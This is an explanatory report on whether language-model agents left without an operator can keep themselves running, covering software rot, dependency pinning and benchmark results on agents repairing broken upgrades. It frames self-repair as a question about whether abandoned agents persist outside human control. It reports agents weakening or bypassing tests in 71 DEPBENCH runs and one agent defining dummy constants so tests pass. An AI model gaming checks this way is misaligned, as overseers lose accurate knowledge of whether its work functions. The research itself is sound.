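# Whether language-model agents can maintain their own code, dependencies and model access

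## What must keep working for an agent to run without its operator?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Ordinary software called the harness sends the model a description of the situation. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch, and the harness performs it and returns the result. This loop repeats until the task ends. Some agents do tasks with no natural end, such as trading, answering mail or publishing posts, and they run until the loop stops. A coding agent works mainly by reading, writing and running code.

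Nearly every agent has an operator, the person or firm that set it up, pays for it and fixes it when it breaks. An unattended agent keeps running without one, perhaps because the operator died, lost the passwords or stopped caring. How long it lasts depends partly on money and partly on maintenance, because software that nobody maintains tends to stop working. People already use coding agents to maintain other software, which raises the question of whether an agent could maintain itself.

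### The parts

As an example, a hypothetical agent of modest size runs on a rented server. Its harness is a Python program with 40 dependencies, which are packages written by other people. It calls five outside services and one hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. It pays for all this from a prepaid account.

| Part | In the example agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One hosted model | The provider, at any time |
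| Harness | A Python program | Anyone with write access to the server, which may include the agent |
| Dependencies | 40 packages, each fixed at an exact version | Their maintainers publish new versions; the agent's copies stay as they are until something on the server replaces them |
| Outside services | Web search, email, file storage, a news feed, payments | The company behind each service |
| Credentials and money | Access keys for the model and the services; a prepaid balance | Providers can cancel keys or let them expire; the balance falls with use |
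| Machine | A rented server | The hosting company controls the hardware; the operating system changes only through updates |

The long-running agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, had a similar setup. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, persistent storage, an email account and enough access to modify its own infrastructure.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the operating cost of such a system as a sum:

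$$C = M + T + S + F + W$$

Here $C$ is the total cost over some period, $M$ the cost of model calls, $T$ that of paid tools and services, $S$ that of rented computing and storage, $F$ the transaction fees, and $W$ the waste from failed attempts. An agent covers its costs when its expected revenue over the period is at least $C$. The formula has no separate term for maintenance. A broken part would show up as retries, and a repair as extra model calls. The example agent earns nothing, so it will have to stop when its balance runs out, even if its code still works. A breakdown can stop it much earlier.

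### Software rot

A program that once worked can fail later, although nobody has touched it, because the packages it loads, the operating system or the services it contacts have changed. Programmers call this software rot, or code rot. According to *An introduction to Docker for reproducible research* (2014), which deals with scientific code, packages receive regular updates that fix bugs, add features or drop old ones, and any of these can alter what the unchanged program produces.

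In February 2026, version 82 of setuptools, a tool that many Python packages need in order to build and install, removed a module named pkg_resources that older packages still used. The maintainers had marked the module for removal more than two years earlier, as a developer of the cloud software OpenStack recalled in the mailing-list thread *setuptools v82.0.0 breaks a bunch of things by removing pkg_resources* (2026), but builds still broke. *Setuptools 82+* (2026), a change notice for the Linux distribution Fedora, estimated that about 130 of Fedora's packages would fail to build. An abandoned program would break in the same way, without the active maintainers these projects have to read the warnings.

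Agents depend on more things outside themselves than most programs do. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes an agent as looking static to its user, like a spreadsheet, while operating as a live service on top of a changing ecosystem. It can therefore get worse or fail even if the user never edits it. Agents can also age because of changes inside them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's effective state keeps changing even if its model never does, because the agent compresses its history, retrieves from a growing memory store and revises stored facts.

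### Forced changes, optional changes and pinning

Whether software rot can be delayed depends on who decides when a change arrives. An optional change, such as a new package version, reaches the agent only if the agent or its installer fetches it. A forced change, such as a provider shutting down a hosted model, affects the agent whatever it does.

Many developers unintentionally make optional updates automatic. In npm, the main package system for JavaScript, a developer who writes "^1.2.0" accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but excluding, 2.0.0, and npm installs the newest version in that range. This practice, called floating, works as long as package authors keep breaking changes out of minor releases, which they often fail to do. Pinning a package to one exact version stops its automatic updates.

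Pinning has to cover every package, including those that other packages bring in. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) found that the median JavaScript project in their GitHub sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones. They simulated a year of package releases for 20,000 projects and found that pinning only the direct dependencies reduced the average number of automatic updates from 30.3, under the projects' real settings, to only 24.9. For a finished application, a lock file solves this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and indirect. The example agent's list of 40 packages is complete in this way, so on a server that nobody touches, its harness will load the same code next year as today and avoid most dependency problems.

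Pinning affects only copies that the agent holds, so it does not protect the model or the five services. UT Dallas, a university that offers hosted models through its CometAI platform, says that calls to a model that has reached its end of life will receive an error. *Treat upstream catalogs as mutable*, by the developer yongrean (2026), describes an agent that called a free hosted model. One Tuesday afternoon, every autonomous cycle began to fail with a 404 ("not found") error because the catalogue no longer held a model of that name. A reader replied that providers also rename models without notice. Providers usually publish retirement dates in advance, but a pinned harness does not act on them.

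Outside changes can also break a machine whose software is never updated. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and in 2021 the internet's standards body deprecated the two oldest versions still in use. Computers that support nothing newer cannot reach most websites today, including the sites that host the patches. The root certificates a computer uses to check a website's identity also expire, and a machine that never renews them gradually loses its connections.

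Pinning protects 40 of the example agent's 46 outside components (the 40 packages, but not the five services or the model). That count overstates the protection, because the agent cannot work for long without the other six. A change to one of them can also force the agent to update a pinned package. For example, if the email service replaces its interface and the pinned email package supports only the old one, the agent must update that package, and the new version may require newer versions of others.

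### What pinning costs

Pinning dependencies postpones maintenance, and the work needed grows in the meantime. He and colleagues simulated a year in which developers did no maintenance, which fits the case of an abandoned agent fairly well. Averaged over five dates in that year, projects had 2.70 known vulnerable packages with pinning, compared with 2.13 under their real settings, and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies, compared with 5.96. The median project had no known vulnerable package either way, so the extra exposure falls on a minority of projects with many dependencies. A known vulnerability need not stop an agent from running, since many are hard to exploit, but it matters more if the agent regularly reads email and web pages from strangers.

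Pinning does keep out malicious updates, where an attacker takes over a package and publishes a poisoned version. He and colleagues found that this benefit shrinks as projects grow, and that beyond about 498 dependencies, pinning the direct ones increases the exposure. They attribute the increase to npm installing several versions of one package side by side, and they do not expect it in other package systems. Most of those must find a single version of each package that meets every requirement, so the more packages require exact versions, the more conflicts arise and the harder it becomes to update any one package.

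People overlook the need to reinstall software. A pinned program on a working disk keeps running, but after a disk failure or a move to another server it must be reassembled from whatever the public package registries still offer. When He and colleagues tried to resolve the dependencies of the projects they studied as of past dates, 16.4% of attempts failed for npm packages and 12.3% for GitHub projects. Missing packages accounted for 37% of those failures, or about one attempt in twenty overall. Some of these packages had probably never been public, so the true rate of disappearance is probably lower.

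When Python's installer, pip, builds a package from source, it by default creates a temporary environment and downloads the build tools afresh, with no upper limit on their versions. The example agent's list of 40 exact versions does not include those tools. A participant in the Python forum thread *pkg_resources removal* reported a similar fault: an older dependency needed pkg_resources, had set no limit on the version of setuptools, and "will no longer install". An earlier setuptools release, version 78, turned a warning into an error. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that this immediately broke the building of many source packages already in the public store. Ordinary users of packages that also come ready-built, such as the popular library Requests, were not affected. The example agent could therefore run without trouble for two years, then fail to reinstall the same 40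 versions after losing its server.

### The decay argument and the reply

One could argue from this that an abandoned agent will eventually stop working. The model's provider and the five services will keep changing what they offer, and the agent cannot refuse those changes, some of which will break it. While the operator was around, each break took somebody an afternoon to fix. With the operator gone, the first serious break is permanent. If that is right, nobody needs to find a runaway agent and switch it off, because routine changes to the services it depends on will eventually stop it.

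In the decay argument, an agent has stopped when it no longer gets work done, whether or not a process is still running. Abandoned agents that keep running therefore don't necessarily count against it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists as a known bad practice that firms let abandoned agents "persist indefinitely" because they have no process to retire them. But somebody still pays for those agents, and AWS is warning about cost and security exposure, which an agent can create without doing anything useful. yongrean's agent also persisted, in the sense that its cycles kept starting.

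*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, takes the opposite view for agents on blockchains. According to the paper, such an agent does not die but "can only go bankrupt", and anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. This seems right about the wallet and the contract code, which a blockchain keeps in place by design. It is much less convincing about the model. The agent buys its model calls from a computing network, and money does not help if the network has dropped the model or changed how programs must call it. Hu and Fangting mention that models get deprecated and swapped after the owner has gone, but they do not explain the hard part, which is who does the swapping.

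The better reply to the decay argument is that the agent does the repairs. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on AI agents as economic actors, describes systems that respond to a changed interface by diagnosing the problem, modifying their code and trying alternatives without human help. Qu and colleagues set out a procedure in which the agent observes its own performance, proposes an update, tests it away from the live system, deploys it, monitors the result, and rolls back if things get worse. An agent that ran this loop reliably would handle each forced change much as its operator would have, and the decay argument would lose its main premise.

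Neither paper tests the reply. Qu and colleagues also list reliable self-modification among the unsolved problems, because attempts at self-improvement can damage behaviour that worked before. An agent that maintains itself can introduce faults through its own edits, which a frozen program cannot do. The reply holds only if the agent has a high repair rate (the probability that it correctly repairs a change that has broken it) and its repairs cause little new breakage. The agent's expected lifetime can be calculated from these two quantities, but they have to be measured in experiments.

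### Three levels of difficulty

"Can it repair itself?" covers tasks of very different difficulty, and success at the easy ones says little about the others.

The easiest level is directed repair, in which someone tells the agent what is wrong and supplies tests that pass once the fault is fixed. For example, a package renames a function, the error message includes the line number, and the agent edits the code until the tests pass. This level is also the easiest to measure. An unattended agent will occasionally meet it, when a forced change produces a clear error and the harness has good tests.

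In unaided diagnosis, the agent must find the fault without a bug report. Suppose the example agent's news feed starts to deliver its headlines under a new field name. The harness looks for the old name, gets nothing, and passes an empty list to the model, which treats this as a quiet news day. No error appears. To repair this failure, the agent would have to suspect that several quiet days in a row are odd, then trace the empty lists to its own code. The fix itself might take one line. An operator who glanced at the output once a week would probably catch the problem.

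In self-repair, an agent has to fix the program or model access that it runs on. A coding agent that makes a bad edit to somebody else's project can read the error and try again, but if the example agent makes a bad edit to its own harness, the loop that would read the error may not start. The edit can still be rolled back if something outside the edited code does it, such as a small separate program that restores the last good version. The operator or the agent must have set this up before the failure.

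Loss of the model is the extreme case. The harness and packages are intact and each cycle starts on time, but it ends in an error that no model is left to read and work around. The agent can keep running only if it found the provider's notice and switched models while the old one still worked, or if its harness already contained code that tries a substitute. An expired key for the model's service has the same effect.

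## Can coding agents repair code that a dependency upgrade has broken?

Researchers have measured directed repair most thoroughly on dependency upgrades. Typically, a new version of a package contains a breaking change, and someone has to adapt the project's own code. Many public projects keep the old code, the repair and the tests, so researchers can give an agent the same task the developer had. The best success rates reported in these studies range from 27% to 99%, mostly because the studies chose different upgrades and graded repairs differently.

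### One repair, step by step

js-wacz is a small JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. It uses glob, a package that finds files whose names match a pattern. One line of its main source file loads the package with `import glob from 'glob'`, and a later line loops over the files that `glob.sync(path)` returns.

Dependabot, a GitHub bot that proposes new package versions, opened a pull request to move js-wacz from glob 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The bot changed only the lock file and the manifest, which lists the project's dependencies. But programs using the new version of glob had to import `globSync` by name, and the old way of reaching the `sync` function no longer worked. A human contributor therefore added a second commit that changed the import to `import { globSync } from 'glob'` and the call to `globSync(path)`. The test file needed the same edit because it used the old call to count the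 files it expected.

The agent has to install the new version, work out what replaced the old function, and find every line that relied on it. If it changes only the import, the program still calls something that no longer exists. In js-wacz, the repair takes two lines in one source file. The same kind of repair is harder in a project that wraps the old function in its own code and uses the wrapper in dozens of places.

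### DEPBENCH

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, use the js-wacz upgrade as the worked example for DEPBENCH, a benchmark of 203 similar tasks. They started from 4,660 upgrade requests that a bot had opened, a person had added code to, and the maintainers had accepted. These upgrades probably broke something, because otherwise nobody would have needed to add code. Luo and colleagues then separated each request into the version change, the developer's repair and the changed tests, and rebuilt each project in a container (a sealed, reproducible copy of its environment).

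A request became a task only if the project gave the right result in four different states:

| State of the project | Required result | What the check excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | Pass | Projects that were already broken |
| New package and new tests, old code | Fail | Upgrades that break nothing |
| New package, new tests and the developer's repair | Pass | Repairs that do not work |
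| Old package, new tests and the developer's repair | Fail | Tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading |

Only 4.4% of the requests passed the filters: 68 from npm, 65 from Java projects, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust and 10 from Python. The filters were strict because tasks can be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues audited BeyondSWE, an earlier benchmark, and found that one of its "dependency migration" tasks actually reworked how a program scored multiple-choice answers.

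The agent receives the working project as it stood before the upgrade and an instruction naming the upgrade, and it has 60 minutes. It may run commands, edit files, download packages and read documentation. It cannot see the developer's repair or the new tests, and the evaluation software blocks the project's own GitHub pages. When the agent finishes, the software adds the new tests and runs them.

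Luo and colleagues tested ten configurations, each a model paired with a harness, with one attempt per task. The table shows how many of the 203 tasks each one solved.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 70 | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 | not tested | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 57 | not tested | 57 | 53 |

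The best configuration solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.5% to 56.1%). GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks in the Copilot CLI harness than in Claude Code. At least one of the ten configurations solved 138 tasks (68%), and none solved the other 65. An agent could not reach 68% just by making ten attempts, because without the hidden tests it would not know which attempt had worked.

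These were leading models at the time of the tests, but newer ones exist. Luo and colleagues used one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to help classify the failures but did not test it on the tasks. The newest models would probably do better than 49.3%, but nobody has published by how much. The study tested no open-weight models.

### How the repairs failed

The most common failure was a repair that updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. Luo and colleagues call this incomplete migration and found it in 460 of the 1,262 failed runs (36.5%). In 397 runs the repaired code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 361 the agent misdiagnosed the cause. Some runs had more than one of these labels. The labels are approximate, because they came from two AI models whose answers agreed only moderately, with a third model used to resolve the differences.

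One upgrade renamed the prefix of a family of Java packages from javax to jakarta. Some agents fixed the first compile error they saw and left the old names in other parts of the project. Another upgrade changed how an app sets up PostHog, an analytics service, and how it reports events afterwards. An agent that changed only the setup failed.

Other failures are more debatable. A project that works with GitLab, a code-hosting service, upgraded its GitLab package, whose new version stored identification numbers as 64-bit integers instead of plain ones. Two agents running GPT-5.5 updated part of the project but left one helper function converting the numbers back to plain integers. The hidden tests expected 64-bit numbers throughout, so both agents failed. But the package's migration guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, lets a project either adopt the new type or convert back to the old one,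 so the agents' version may have worked.

Something similar happened with ArcadeDB, a database that supports the Gremlin query language. In the old version of the Gremlin package, adding one to the largest possible long integer raised no error, but the new version reports an overflow. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour and failed because the hidden test required the error. Following the new version is probably right for people who ship a database, but preserving the old behaviour might suit an unattended agent whose only goal is to keep its program working as before. So in some of the 1,262 failures on DEPBENCH, the agent chose differently from the maintainers, but it is unclear how many.

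In 154 runs the agent made no effective upgrade, and 70 of those runs came from one configuration, Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode. In 71 runs (5.6% of the failures) the agent weakened or bypassed tests.

Luo and colleagues then wrote a skill, a page of general instructions that an agent loads before it starts. It tells the agent to confirm the target version, read the documentation for that version, list each old function beside its replacement, search the whole project for the old names, and search again after the last edit. With the skill, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in Codex. They designed the skill after studying failures on the same 203 tasks, so the gain on new upgrades could be smaller, and the six-task gain in Codex could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that agents fail partly because they aren't thorough enough, which takes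 little effort to improve. An operator could leave such a page in an agent's files before disappearing.

### How often does an upgrade break anything?

DEPBENCH measures the repair rate on upgrades that needed a repair. To know how an agent would fare with ordinary upgrades, one also needs the share of them that break something. If $b$ is that share and $r$ is the repair rate, the chance of coming through one upgrade intact is

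$$1 - b(1 - r)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one upgrade in ten breaks something. An agent that repairs 49% of those breakages would then have working code after about 95% of all upgrades, which sounds much better than 49% even though both figures describe the same agent.

The closest measurement of breakage counts affected projects rather than individual upgrades. For *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) took Python projects from a large public collection and ran each project's tests twice, first with the packages available on the date of its saved code and then with those available on 31 July 2025. Among projects that passed the first time, 36.8% failed at least one test the second time, with no change to their code.

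This is a fairly high estimate of software rot because it combines the effects of every package update over the interval (April 2023 to July 2025 in one example) and often a newer version of Python. It also includes timeouts and faults inside the packages themselves, which the researchers removed only afterwards. However, many projects have few tests, so some of the remaining 63.2% probably broke in ways that no test caught.

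The example agent, with its 40 pinned packages, would face a jump this large only if it had to rebuild on current versions after two years.

Both major releases (from 3.9 to 4.0, say) and minor ones (from 3.8 to 3.9) can break code. In a set of 157 Java upgrades from the BUMP benchmark that stopped a project from compiling, 63 were minor releases and three were patches, the smallest kind. BUMP also supplied the tasks for two of the studies below.

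### Java upgrades that stop a program from compiling

BUMP contains 571 reproducible cases from Java projects in which changing the version of one dependency broke the build. Many fail at compilation, which is about the most helpful kind of failure because the compiler reports the file, the line and usually the name of the missing function.

In 2025, the best models fixed a minority of builds broken by dependency upgrades. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that gave a model one broken file at a time, along with the compiler's message, the offending line and a list of changes between the two package versions. The model returned a corrected file and the pipeline rebuilt the project. Across 103 upgrades, the best of five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, repaired 27% of the builds completely, although it fixed 78% of the individual errors.

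The gap between 27% and 78% arises because a build succeeds only when every error is gone. If a model fixes each error independently with probability 0.78, it fixes all five errors in a build $0.78^5 \approx 29\%$ of the time. Five was the median number of errors for major releases in the set of 157. This calculation is rough, because real errors are not independent and many upgrades cause only one or two, but the same effect probably explains part of the incomplete migration in DEPBENCH.

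Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, gave those 157 cases to agents that could rebuild the project and try again. Their system, BigBag, requires the agent to write a separate program that edits the broken code, instead of editing it directly, so that other projects broken by the same upgrade can reuse the program. The headline fix rate of 78.6%, achieved by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, counts only the 84 cases in which Gemini produced a valid rewriting program. Of those 84 programs, 66 repaired the project, which is 42% of all 157 cases.

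The 42% figure probably understates how often agents can keep software running. Some agents ignored the instruction and edited the source files directly, and the researchers counted those runs as failures because they produced nothing reusable. An agent that repairs its own program has no reason to avoid direct edits.

The reusable programs usually failed on other projects. When the researchers applied 16 of them to 129 projects that the same upgrades had broken, 43 compiled. In 72 of the 86 failures, the program ran but made no changes, because the project used the package differently. An unattended agent therefore could not rely on downloading a fix written for another project.

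On two very large upgrades, all four models failed to produce a working program with at least one of the two rewriting libraries. Upgrading Flyway, a database tool, from version 3.2.1 to 9.15.0 involved 1,551 breaking changes, and upgrading snakeyaml, a package that reads configuration files, caused 271 compile errors in one project. An agent that has pinned its packages for years could face upgrades this large.

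### Famous libraries and visible tests

Two other studies report much higher rates. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepBench, a collection of 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries, such as the move from version 2 to 3 of Vue, a library for building web pages. This collection is separate from the 203-task DEPBENCH, although three Microsoft researchers worked on both.

One method condenses the release notes into short rules (this old name becomes that new name), finds the lines those rules affect, adds advice suited to the kind of change, and then calls the model once to make the repair. With GPT-5.5, it repaired 85 of 95 projects (89.5%) without running a build. Without release notes, GPT-5.5 on its own repaired 82.1% and Codex repaired 87.4%. The difference between Codex and the method could be due to chance.

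Giving the agents the full, unedited release notes lowered Codex's success rate from 87.4% to 73.7% and that of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, from 81.1% to 57.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant material in the notes and say that the models often concluded that no change was necessary. However, they report 83 successes and 21 empty patches for Codex on 95 tasks. These counts cannot both be right, because every project fails without a repair and so an empty patch cannot be a success. The finding that raw notes hurt performance rests on the success rates and may well be right, but the explanation is less certain.

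Repair rates depended a good deal on the kind of change. Every method with results broken down by type repaired all 23 projects that only had to load the library from a new location. Of the 20 projects that had to adopt a new way of structuring the program, the best method repaired 70%.

The highest repair rate was on TimeMachine-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, repaired 99 of 100 projects and Qwen3-Coder, the best open-weight model, repaired 90. Fujii and colleagues checked by hand 196 projects that had broken over time, and kept 100 that one experienced programmer could repair within two hours by editing the code. The median repair was two lines. Agents could call their model up to 100 times and run the grading tests up to ten times.

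One of those projects checks genetic data with pandas, a popular data package that had removed a function for adding rows and renamed some options for reading files. The agent has to fix the resulting errors in stages, because the first error hides the next, and it can do this because each test run shows whether the last edit helped. Fujii and colleagues call their results an optimistic upper bound, mainly because their selection left out harder projects.

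Agents sometimes passed the tests without repairing the project. In one case, a network-management package had moved some constants to a new location. Claude Sonnet 4 tried several possible locations, then defined dummy constants to remove the import error. The tests passed, but any untested code that used the constants would now get the wrong values. Agents also made unnecessary edits. On average, 78% of the lines that Claude Sonnet 4 changed matched the minimal repair, compared with 54% for GPT-5, partly because GPT-5 inserted duplicate lines.

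### Why the rates differ

| Study | Tasks | Help available during the repair | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byam, Reyes and colleagues | 103 Java upgrades with compile errors | One model call per broken file | 27% |
| BigBag, Reyes and colleagues | 157 Java upgrades with compile errors | Repeated builds, but the agent must write a rewriting program | 42% of all cases; 78.6% of valid programs |
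| DEPBENCH, Luo and colleagues | 203 upgrades in five ecosystems that needed a person's repair | Repeated builds and existing tests; grading tests hidden | 49.3%; 56.7% with the skill |
| DepRepair, Yang and colleagues | 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries | One repair call, no builds | 89.5% |
| TimeMachine-bench, Fujii and colleagues | 100 Python projects that a person could repair in two hours | Up to ten runs of the grading tests | 99% |

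Better models explain some of the spread in scores, mainly the low Byam figure, but not the gap between DEPBENCH and the two highest scores. TimeMachine-bench used older models than DEPBENCH did. Codex with GPT-5.5 was tested in both Luo and colleagues' study and Yang and colleagues', and it solved 48.8% of the tasks in one and 87.4% in the other. It got the lower score despite the extra help of being able to build the project. The upgrades or the grading must differ between the studies, and probably both do.

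Familiarity is a likely cause. Many tutorials and public repositories cover the move from Vue 2 to Vue 3, and models have presumably seen a lot of them in training, whereas DEPBENCH draws on whatever packages the bots happened to upgrade. The size of a repair seems to matter less than one might expect. The developers' repairs in Yang and colleagues' set cover a median of ten files, but many consist of the same replacement made repeatedly.

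The hidden tests in DEPBENCH often check changed behaviour as well as whether the program builds. A compiler would not have flagged the Gremlin overflow, for example. Of the 55 tasks whose tests combined several kinds of change, 29 were solved by none of the four GPT-5.5 configurations, compared with 8 of the 47 tasks where only the test data or setup had changed.

The programming language has a smaller and less certain effect. On DEPBENCH, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 40 of 65 Java tasks but only 26 of 68 npm tasks, which fits the idea that a strict compiler guides the agent to the broken lines. Rust also has a strict compiler, but no configuration solved more than 9 of its 20 tasks, though 20 tasks are too few to settle the question.

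Which of these rates applies to an unattended agent depends on how it can check its work. Suppose a forced change requires the example agent to update its email package, and the new version renames a function. The program stops with a clear error, and the agent can test each fix by sending itself a message. This resembles TimeMachine-bench, and current models should usually succeed. If the new version instead returns dates in another time zone, the program keeps running without an error. Unless the operator wrote a test for this, the agent is in the same position as the DEPBENCH agents, which had to guess what the hidden tests would check.

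The benchmarks are in one respect harder than what an unattended agent faces, because they all rule out the simplest repair, which is to go back to the old version. Fujii and colleagues excluded projects that could be fixed only that way, because a maintained project needs the newer version for security or support. An abandoned agent often doesn't need the newer version, so going back is a good repair that takes little skill, as long as the old package is still available and the services the package contacts still accept it.

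In other respects, the benchmarks are easier than self-maintenance. The instruction in DEPBENCH names the upgrade, so the agent knows where to look, and every task starts from a healthy project. An agent that maintains its own code starts each repair from code its earlier repairs have changed, including any dummy constants and duplicate lines they left behind.

### An upgrade that passed its checks

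Companies already let software perform upgrades at scale. Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology, wrote in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (September 2026) that an in-house system makes large changes across the company's services every day and automatically merges the vast majority once they pass safety checks. For more than a year, agents have handled some of the more complex changes, including a Java migration across backend services that took three days. This is probably close to the best that agents currently achieve in routine maintenance, although Singer does not say how many of Spotify's nearly 3,000 services the migration covered or how much engineers had to correct.

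Earlier in 2026, an automated dependency upgrade passed Spotify's checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer does not attribute the upgrade to an AI agent, and an ordinary bot could just as easily have caused the failure, because the weakness was in the checks. Spotify has far more checks than a single agent on a rented server is likely to have.

The company responded by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to undo changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the service. With that schedule, a person is nearby when an upgrade goes wrong. An unattended agent has no one nearby, but it can undo a bad upgrade by keeping its old packages on disk and restoring them, if it has some way of learning that the upgrade was bad.

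## Does code hold up when an agent maintains it for months?

The upgrade benchmarks start every task from a healthy project, but an agent that maintains its own program has to build on its earlier repairs, including any mistakes in them. Scores on single tasks therefore tend to overstate how well an agent would maintain a program over many changes.

Suppose an agent gets each change right with probability 0.9. If no change affects any other, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$, and on average one of the ten is wrong. If mistakes also make later work harder, so that the agent gets only 60% of changes right after its first error, the chance of a perfect run is still 35%, but the average number of wrong changes doubles to about two. A perfect run therefore becomes less likely as the sequence gets longer even when mistakes don't affect later work, and this is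 true for human developers too. It is harder to find out whether an agent's mistakes also make its later work worse, and most of the benchmarks below cannot separate the two effects.

A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. An inherited failure is a test that already fails in the code that the next task starts from.

### Regressions over up to twenty rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of snapshots from 68 Python projects. The snapshots in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. Two agents start from the earlier snapshot and have up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the later snapshot's tests. In each round, the architect agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and the programmer agent edits the code to meet them. Neither may run tests, because the evaluation software does that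 between rounds.

Chen and colleagues measure progress with a quantity they call normalized change. Let $s$ be the number of tests that the starting code passes, $d$ the number that the developers' later version passes, and $x$ the number that the agent's current code passes. Then

$$\text{normalized change} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x-s}{d-s} & \text{when } x \ge s \\[2ex] \dfrac{x-s}{s} & \text{when } x < s \end{cases}$$

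Suppose the starting code passes 80 tests and the developers' later version passes 100. An agent that gets the code to pass 90 tests has closed half the gap and scores $10/20 = 0.5$. An agent that damages the code until only 60 tests pass scores $-20/80 = -0.25$. The overall score averages these scores over the rounds and can give later rounds more weight.

An agent that fixes 15 tests and breaks 5 also scores 0.5, so the formula hides regressions. Chen and colleagues therefore report the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which the agent never broke a passing test. Most of the 20 models had a rate below 25%, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%.

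These rates sound worse than they are. For an agent that uses all 20 rounds, a 7% chance of a regression in each round is enough to lower the rate to about 25%. The measure also counts regressions that the agent repaired one round later, and the agents were not allowed to run tests, a restriction that an agent on its own server would not have. There is no clear sign that regressions became more common in later rounds. They did for 12 of the 20 models, which is about what chance would produce.

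For every provider, each newer model outscored the older ones, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. The paper dates from early 2026, so the models available now would probably score higher.

To build SWE-CI's tasks, Chen and colleagues cut each project's history wherever its dependencies changed and kept the stretches in between. The 233 days therefore include a lot of work on the project's own code but no package upgrades, so SWE-CI doesn't measure software rot.

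### The same work, alone and in sequence

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, divides the development of seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. In one setting, the agent started every milestone from a correct copy of the project. In the other, it worked through the same milestones in order on a single copy, building on its own code. Scores fell from above 80% in the first setting to at most 38% in the second, which Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in the OpenHands harness. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

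The score for a milestone combines recall, the share of required new tests that the agent got to pass, with precision, which compares the tests it fixed with the tests it broke:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{broken}} + 1}$$

The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that should keep passing. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones has a recall of 100% and a precision of 51%. Its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 68%, although it has broken fewer than 0.3% of the old tests. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the program has stopped working.

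Even so, the agents rarely solved a milestone completely. The best rate was 13%, for Gemini 3 Pro, and most of those milestones came early in the sequence. Recall rose steadily over the sequence, but precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new features late in the sequence but did not prevent regressions from piling up.

*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents maintain Python packages from one release to the next. The agent receives a description of what the next release should do, writes the code, and then does the same for the release after that. The benchmark has 12 chains of releases from nine packages, with 155 releases in all. One chain takes the web framework Flask from version 2.0.0 to 2.3.3 in 17 steps.

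Across nine combinations of model and harness, the agents passed an average of 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8%, but it broke roughly one previously passing test for every four new ones it passed. In these runs, the agents had one chance to fix errors that stopped the tests from running at all, such as a failed import. Without that chance, the average fell to 39.7%. At the end of a chain, Claude Opus 4.7's code still passed 91.9% of the final release's tests, so the packages were incomplete and partly faulty but still mostly worked.

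In SWE-Chain, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $150 per chain, or roughly $12 per release, which would be a noticeable expense for an agent working alone on a prepaid balance. The wording of the task greatly affected precision in the one chain where the researchers varied it, for the testing tool pytest. Precision was 7.8% when the agent received only statements of the problems to solve, and 88.1% when the description also set out expectations and constraints. The share of new tests passed barely changed (62.6% against 66.1%). With raw release notes and linked bug reports, precision was 8.9%. An unattended agent would mostly work from release notes like these, because nobody writes it a careful description. This is only one chain, though, and a single bad edit to a tool like pytest can probably break most of its tests at once.

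The newest models do better, but their success rates still drop a lot over a sequence of changes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through two to ten stages (3.6 on average). The agent can run its own checks but never learns whether it passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features. Across all ten agents, the figures were 62.7% and 28.5%.

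That fall is close to what independent chances of failure at each stage would produce. An agent with a 0.836 probability of passing each stage would complete 3.6 stages about 52% of the time, close to the 49.3% observed. The same calculation for all ten agents gives about 19%, below the observed 28.5%. So the fall in success does not by itself show that early mistakes damage later work.

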